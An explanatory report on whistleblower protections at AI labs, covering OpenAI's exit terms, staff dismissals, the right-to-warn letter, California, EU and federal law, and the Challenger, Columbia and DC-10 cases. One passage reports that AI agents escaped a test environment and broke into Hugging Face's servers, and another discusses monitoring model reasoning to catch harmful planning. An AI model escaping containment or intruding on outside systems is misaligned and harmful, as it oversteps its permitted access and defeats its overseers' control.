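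Staff on work visas face an additional deadline. Someone on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Losing the job can also set back an application for permanent residence. An experienced AI researcher can probably find work at another lab within 60 days, but she may not be able to spend six months writing about what she saw. Like unvested equity, the visa rules push her towards a competitor. They also make dismissal much more frightening than a planned resignation, because she can't line up another job first.

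The damage to an objector's reputation is harder to measure. Future employers may worry that she will make trouble for them too, especially if her last employer accused her of leaking. Yet several prominent objectors have done well. Jan Leike moved straight to Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year. These are famous people with rare skills, and a junior engineer or a member of the policy staff has less reason to expect the same success.

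### OpenAI's exit papers

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign papers that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. He understood from the papers and from his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity if he did not sign within 60 days. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If OpenAI had made the same threat after its valuation rose tenfold, he would have been risking about $17 million.

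Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 and then published the documents behind them. OpenAI gave its staff units that carried a claim on future profits, rather than ordinary shares. To keep units that had already vested, departing employees had to sign a general release within 60 days, giving up legal claims against the company. The release included a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and employees also had to keep the agreement itself secret.

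In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days instead of 60, and when one person asked for another week to study the papers, OpenAI resisted. A week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands an unusual form of equity and to decide whether to give up a large amount of money.

OpenAI could also pressure departing employees without cancelling their equity, because the documents gave it broad power to decide who could sell in a tender offer. A former employee might keep her units but never be able to sell them, so a promise not to cancel vested equity would not by itself have protected her.

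After the first Vox article, Altman apologised and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. His signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI these powers. He may have signed without reading them closely, but the terms affected every employee's pay, and a chief executive should have known about them. OpenAI may also never have cancelled any units, but it would not have needed to if the threat got nearly everyone to sign.

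OpenAI then told staff that it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had refused to sign. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clause unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. That exception probably covered only a few people, but they may have been among the most senior. OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". The announcement did not mention tender offers, which OpenAI addressed only in June.

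These terms changed only after one person was willing to lose nearly everything, documents leaked, and a week of bad press followed. Staff who had signed could not warn colleagues about the clause, so new employees had little chance of learning about it before they accepted their shares.

### Terms at other labs

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said it had stopped doing so, had never tied them to vested equity, and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Severance is extra money, so an employee who turns it down to speak freely still leaves with everything she has earned. OpenAI's terms were much harsher because they threatened pay for work people had already done.

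Google DeepMind has used both noncompete clauses, which delay a move to a rival, and the lifetime ban on criticism that Sofia Liguori made public in 2026. California law voids most noncompetes, so staff in San Francisco can usually change labs faster than colleagues in London.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Employers in most of the United States can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not forbid. Google dismissed protesters in 2019 and 2024. The best-known early case at OpenAI is that of Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team who lost his job in April 2024.

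Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough, particularly from Chinese espionage. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

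OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that he disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also told him he had not been forthcoming during its investigation. He says he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to six months earlier.

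An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. She said the company had dealt with a breach in early 2023 and told the board about it before he joined, though that may not be the incident he had in mind.

The two accounts could both be true, since OpenAI could have found a real breach of its rules after looking for one only because the memo had annoyed managers. The former employee says sharing documents in this way was normal at the company. If so, the rule explains little about why he in particular lost his job. An outsider would need to know how many colleagues had done the same thing without being investigated.

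He was close to his vesting cliff, and OpenAI offered to let him keep nearly $1 million of equity if he signed the exit papers, but he refused and lost it.

### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The outside researchers' report, published in late August, showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though the researchers called their investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment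 to safety* (2026).

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model perform better but left less of its reasoning visible to people. Korbak and Balesni both worked on keeping such reasoning readable, because reading it is one of the main ways to catch a model that is planning something harmful. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation.

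The Free Press Journal, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their Signal chats. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says the company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

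Each of them has described what OpenAI gave as the reason:

| Researcher | Reason they report hearing | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
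| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

In public, OpenAI has been less specific. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct without linking it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

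Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they were the source for The Information and point out that the article harmed their efforts to get labs to agree on limits to unreadable models. They also write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". If so, OpenAI will struggle to show that the policies on sharing information with METR were clear, but Korbak will also find it harder to show that he always followed them.

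OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Someone had apparently leaked details of a secret model design, and weeks earlier an OpenAI engineer had been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that lets outsiders inspect its records also has to control what its staff pass on informally. Disappearing messages look bad in a leak investigation, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and an innocent person who uses them loses messages that could clear her.

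### The effect on those who stayed

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak and the others no longer work at OpenAI, so this evidence is second-hand, and they are not neutral. In a memo to staff, which the company gave to NPR, a research leader at OpenAI said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

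The dismissals could discourage other staff from contacting outsiders even if OpenAI was right about all three. Suppose an engineer has $5 million of unvested equity and thinks that calling an outside evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal, for an expected cost of $50,000. If three colleagues lose their jobs and nobody explains what they did wrong, she might raise her estimate to 10%, which raises the expected cost to $500,000. If OpenAI explained the offence clearly, she could see that she was safe, provided she hadn't done the same thing. OpenAI may have legal or security reasons not to explain, but its silence makes all contact with outsiders seem riskier.

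On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three people dismissed had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

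OpenAI has not used the researchers' dismissal to end its work with METR, although they had also feared it would. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. There is more support for the researchers' other fear, that evaluators would get much less than the "employee level" access Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

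OpenAI still has not said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled, which written rules it thinks they broke, or whether other staff had done similar things and kept their jobs. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the Astra article. The researchers have given their side in some detail, but outsiders can't check it against the messages, some of which may no longer exist.

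## The right-to-warn letter and whistleblower law

In June 2024, a few weeks after the press exposed OpenAI's exit contracts, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies to stop punishing people who warn about the risks of their technology. No company appears to have accepted all of the letter's requests, but lawmakers have since added some protections. In California, employees can now report a large lab to the authorities for breaking its own published safety framework. Breaking such a framework was not an offence when the letter was written.

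### What the signers asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. Only one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name, which fits the letter's claim that some signers feared retaliation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

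The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell anyone else. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
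- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, but they did not specify who would decide whether it was adequate or had failed. Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, objected publicly that staff could then disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He also thought colleagues would stop including safety researchers in sensitive discussions. If he was right, the principle could leave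 potential whistleblowers with less information to report.

### Dangers that no law forbids

The letter's main legal complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. An engineer who discovered in June 2024 that her lab was lying to investors could report a suspected violation of securities law. If she discovered instead that the lab was about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the danger might be far greater, but she would have no violation to report unless a law forbade the release.

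Some whistleblower laws cover dangers as well as violations of law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them. New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers to public health and safety. California, where most of the signers' colleagues worked, protected private employees only if they reported violations of law.

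The letter names no dangerous model, concealed test result or ignored warning, so a reader cannot judge from it how bad things were inside the labs. The signers said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. That reasonably explains the lack of internal evidence, and the case for a reporting channel doesn't depend on anyone having already found something terrible. But the lack of specifics also made it easy for companies to agree with the letter in general terms.

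OpenAI said that rigorous debate about the technology was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new safety and security committee. That October it published its policy on raising concerns. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. Anthropic did not employ any of the signers at the time, but in its October 2024 scaling policy it promised to provide an anonymous way to report violations and not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns. These steps cover much of the first principle and part of the second, but none of the three companies appears to have accepted the fourth.

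### Who the law now protects

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

| Rules | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, all employees | Employees, but not contractors | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, a supervisor, or a colleague able to investigate | Damages, court orders and legal fees |
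| California, "covered" employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague able to investigate | The same |
| EU | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
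| US federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

It is unclear which employees count as "covered" under California's SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, says the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. An employee may therefore have to risk her job before a court decides whether the law protects her. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

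The danger also has to be very large. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Even a very large cyberattack counts only if the model acts without a person directing it. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have been warning about a listed kind of event. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the harm could pass the casualty or damage threshold, which she could hardly have calculated in advance.

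The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. It may not protect disclosures to members of Congress either, because it does not define "federal authority". The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said that contact with outside evaluators was among the reasons they were given.

An employee who does qualify has to show only that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues and can keep it in force during an appeal. In deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues. For someone on a work visa, a quick order that restored her job could help more than damages years later.

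The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI notes will not deter a company with over $500 million in annual revenue. The employee's own lawsuit is the larger threat, since a company whose retaliation cost her millions of dollars in shares might have to pay damages much larger than the fine.

The EU directive covers more people and sometimes lets them go public. A worker with reasonable grounds to believe her information is true can report it to the company or straight to the authorities. She can tell the press if the authorities do not act in time, or if she has good reason to think there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If the company then punishes her, the law presumes retaliation until the company shows otherwise.

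Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without clearly violating their wording. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has also accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. But most frontier research takes place in California and London, outside the EU, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help employees there.

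Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter of support from 22 groups, but the bill was still before the Senate's health and labour committee in mid-2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

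The bill's main attraction is that it would protect warnings about dangers even when they are neither catastrophic nor illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that courts have applied the same "substantial and specific" standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The labour law blog OnLabor prefers the bill to SB 53 because the bill would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure.

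The wording of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is somewhat narrower than its supporters suggest. The reportable offence is a failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. An engineer who reports a new danger to a regulator on the day she finds it might struggle to show that her employer had failed to respond, because it would have had little time to do so.

The bill's remedies would not replace everything a whistleblower could lose. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A dismissed engineer with an H-1B visa might have to leave the country long before then. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year, double back pay would be $600,000. The bill does not mention equity, so if she had also lost $5 million in unvested shares, she would have to recover them through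 reinstatement or persuade a court to include them in her damages. The bill would at least stop her employer from forcing the dispute into private arbitration.

### A test that a lab skipped

Suppose a large lab in California publishes a framework promising to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. An engineer who works on the product learns that the lab released its latest model without running the test. She has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

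If an employee learned before SB 53 that her company had skipped a test it promised to run, the company had not necessarily broken the law. SB 53 now requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it, so skipping a test that is part of the framework violates state law. California's general whistleblower statute then protects her for reporting the violation to a supervisor or a government agency, even if she isn't on the safety team. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation, so she can be protected even if she is mistaken.

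The lab may have broken a second rule. It must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. It reveals the violation if it admits in the summary that it skipped the test, but if it claims to have run the test, it has made a false statement about its compliance, which is also illegal unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

If the promise is voluntary, like much of Anthropic's scaling policy, and not part of the framework that SB 53 requires, skipping the test would not by itself breach the law. But falsely claiming to have run it still might, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

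The lab could also have changed its framework just before the release. It has 30 days to publish a change and its reasons, so for a few weeks the engineer might see an apparent violation of a promise that no longer exists. Her reasonable belief should still protect her, but the public would lose the promise without anyone having broken the law.

She would have a weaker case under the federal bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave employees who report violations of state AI law unprotected. She would have to connect the missing test to a breach of federal law or to a substantial danger that the lab was ignoring. Gitau and colleagues also think the bill could exclude evaluators hired to test frontier models, although it covers independent contractors. This would matter if the lab had hired an outside firm to run the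 test and then cancelled the test.

An employee in a lab's Paris office would look to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Skipping an important test could breach that duty regardless of what the lab had promised. Labs that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to write and follow a safety framework, and the European Commission would consider any failure to do so when deciding whether they had complied with the act.

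Even if California's attorney general received and believed her report, the lab might not suffer much. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier invented example, releasing a model months early was worth $500 million, so the fine would barely affect the decision. A lawsuit could hurt the lab more than the fine, since it would make the breach public and might embarrass the lab in front of customers and staff. But the engineer's report would be exempt from public records requests, so if the attorney general did nothing, outsiders might never hear about it.

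An employee who is protected only when she reports a violation of state law could also lose that protection if Congress overrides the law. A draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also has its own whistleblower protections, reporting duties and compulsory outside audits, according to *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). Whether she would be better or worse off would depend on whether the final law also required a lab to follow its own framework.

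### Internal reporting policies

SB 53 also requires large labs to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must update the employee who made the report monthly, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Regular reports of staff concerns might have given OpenAI's 2023 board a source on safety reviews other than Sam Altman, provided that managers did not soften them.

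The 2024 letter called for more than SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, including a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. LawAI warns that a company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a small safety team can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying. In-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, could run the channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a problem to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still lose her job if the company identified her.

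Published ratings are little evidence of how well these channels work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded seven developers in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after reporters exposed its exit terms. Anthropic has since published its rules for reporting violations of its scaling policy.

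When a lab publishes its whistleblowing policy, outsiders can check whom it covers and whether it forbids retaliation, but not whether staff trust it. OpenAI rated well for publication in 2025, but its October 2026 dismissals may still have left staff afraid to speak. A better rating would need to include how many reports each company received, how long it took to answer them, and what happened to the people who made them. The labs do not appear to publish comparable figures.

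### Evidence from other companies

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from ordinary corporations. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports by employees of US public companies that shared a hotline provider. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements over the next three years. When use of the system was one standard deviation higher, pending lawsuits were about 7% lower and total settlements about 20% lower.

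This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Many of the reports were about ordinary workplace problems such as harassment, which managers usually know how to fix. A lab may find it harder to respond to a warning that its most valuable model is unsafe. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a company with few hotline reports is safe. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees at AI developers. A very low number of reports could mean that employees are afraid to make them.

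Reports to outsiders can also expose wrongdoing, but they often harm the careers of the employees who make them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

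Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The study attributes much of this difference to money. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%, and the government pays for a great deal of healthcare. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many employees stayed silent.

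None of the three sets of AI rules offers such a reward. Adding one to SB 53 might not help much, because even 30% of its maximum penalty would be only $300,000 per violation. An engineer with $5 million in unvested shares would still risk far more than she could gain.

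## Whether engineers' objections have prevented failures in other industries

Engineers in other industries have sometimes stopped a launch or changed a design by objecting, but nobody can say how often, because the best-documented objections are the ones that failed. In those cases, the engineers often had to prove to people who wanted to go ahead that something was dangerous, and they had too little data to do so. Objections have worked better where work could not proceed until someone showed that it was safe.

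### The missing record of prevented failures

After a disaster, investigators often find that someone had warned of it. When managers heed a warning and fix the problem, there is usually no inquiry. False alarms also leave few records, since an engineer has little reason to publicise a danger that turned out not to exist.

Suppose engineers in some industry object to 100 flaws, each of which would cause a disaster if left alone. Managers fix 80 of the flaws and ignore the other 20, which lead to 20 disasters. Investigators find an ignored warning in every case. Someone who read only their reports would conclude that objecting never works, although in this example it prevented 80 of 100 disasters.

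The managers would also be misled. Only 20 of the 470 objections they rejected, about 4%, ended in disaster, so overruling engineers would nearly always seem to have been right. Of the 530 objections they accepted, 80 saved lives and 450 led to needless delay or expense, but often nobody could tell which were which.

Real figures on how often engineers' objections prevent failures don't seem to exist, and the disasters below can't supply them. The disasters are still good evidence of how objections fail, because the inquiries obtained testimony and internal documents that companies and agencies rarely publish.

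### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. In a teleconference the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching, according to detailed testimony to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident.

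The engineers were worried about the cold because the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the O-rings had never flown below 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, said that cold rubber would be harder and would take longer to fill the joint. After the 53°F launch in January 1985, he had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

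But gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly thought the signs were much worse after the cold launch, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape.

Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53 degrees. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, disputed his reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" but would not recommend a launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

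Instead, its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, with photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

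Boisjoly testified that he had done all he could, and that managers had the right to decide once they had heard from their engineers. Like the officials who doubted the Vietnam War, he was able to state his case but did not change the outcome. He could have told NASA on the open line that he still disagreed, but that would have meant contradicting his employer in front of a major customer. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate NASA.

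Several officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument. The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their own level, so they did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or Gene Thomas, the launch director. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but the commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

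Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, his team found itself trying to prove that they would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals did not fail, so any "proof" that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

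A more reasonable standard would have compared the risk of launching with the harm of waiting. Suppose losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay. Waiting a day for warmer weather is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the shuttle by more than 0.1 percentage points, and Boisjoly's evidence was probably enough to suggest it would. But engineers can find a risk of this size before almost any launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

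### Vaughan's challenge to the usual story

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake rather than misconduct. She had begun her research expecting to find that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule, which is how many people remember the case. But when she looked into the three most controversial alleged violations, she found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

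Vaughan calls the process that led to the Challenger disaster the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage to the O-rings, made a repair or worked out why the damage was tolerable, and the shuttle came back safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they added heat-resistant putty as a further seal. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. In a passage of her book that Times Higher Education quotes, Vaughan stresses that engineers and managers "together developed" this view of the danger.

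Boisjoly's testimony supports her on this point. The main chart he showed on the teleconference also set out why Thiokol had considered it safe to keep flying with damaged seals, at least in normal weather. He was asking NASA to treat the cold as a new kind of danger after he and his colleagues had spent years helping to explain why similar damage was tolerable.

The managers still bear some of the blame. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the commission found that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable. Mulloy had also waived a launch restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know. Vaughan may be right that he followed the rules, but if so, the rules let one manager repeatedly set aside a warning without telling his superiors.

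If Vaughan is right, an objection the night before launch comes very late. An engineer has a better chance of stopping a problem from being accepted as normal when it first appears, but she then has even less evidence that it is serious.

### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A large piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch 16 days earlier, and hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. All seven astronauts died. Engineers had seen the impact on film and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers turned them down.

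The independent board that investigated the accident counted three requests for pictures. Analysts who had reviewed the launch film made the first on the second day of the flight, according to the board's report, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-led the team assessing the damage, made another on the sixth day. Managers decided against pictures the next morning.

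The engineers' evidence was even weaker than Thiokol's. The computer model they used predicted that the foam would have cut all the way through a heat-resistant tile. But Boeing had built the model for much smaller debris, and the model usually overestimated damage, so the team set the result aside. The team asked for pictures because it didn't know how bad the damage was.

Managers wanted to know whether anyone had a "mandatory" need for the pictures. According to the full report, the engineers needed pictures to judge the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before they could get any. The board thought managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, much as Lund had described 17 years earlier.

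Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to refuse again. Other members of his team told the board they had feared ridicule if they pressed harder.

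NASA also had safety staff whose job was to provide an independent check. They attended the meetings but did not challenge the analysis, and the most senior safety official at headquarters deferred to the programme's managers about the pictures.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had said in a meeting that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage during the flight. NASA later examined this at the board's request and found that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible. By working around the clock, NASA might have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch on 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air.

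But NASA's rescue plan assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day and knew about the damage before the seventh. The film analysts asked early enough, but Rocha's request on the sixth day would have left almost no time. His objection might not have saved the crew even if managers had agreed immediately.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the control cables beneath it, but the crew managed to land. Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, a subcontractor that built the aircraft's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. Two weeks after the accident, he wrote a memo to his superior, J. B. Hurt, which is quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. He called it "inevitable" that more doors would come open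 and wrote that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft.

Applegate's evidence was much stronger than Boisjoly's because the same kind of door had already blown off during a ground test in 1970 and then in flight. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) adds that Applegate criticised McDonnell Douglas for leaving the floor without vents. Without them, even a perfect door would not protect the aircraft if a bomb or a collision let the air out of the hold.

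Applegate's memo still changed nothing. Convair's managers decided not to warn McDonnell Douglas because they assumed it already knew about the problem. They were probably right, but a formal warning from the company that built the fuselage would have been harder to ignore. Applegate's objection never reached McDonnell Douglas, which could have redesigned the door and floor, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could have required the redesign.

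The FAA had drafted an order requiring changes to the DC-10's door. Its head then agreed to let McDonnell Douglas issue service bulletins instead, which airlines did not have to follow. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls this "a gentleman's agreement". Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that several aircraft still lacked the changes eight months later.

On 3 March 1974 the rear door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris, and all 346 people on board died. According to the plane's maintenance records, the manufacturer had made all the recommended changes, but investigators found a support plate missing from the door. The FAA doubts whether a compulsory order would have prevented the crash, since the same false record could have satisfied the order. Design News argues that any one of the measures the FAA required afterwards would probably have saved the passengers.

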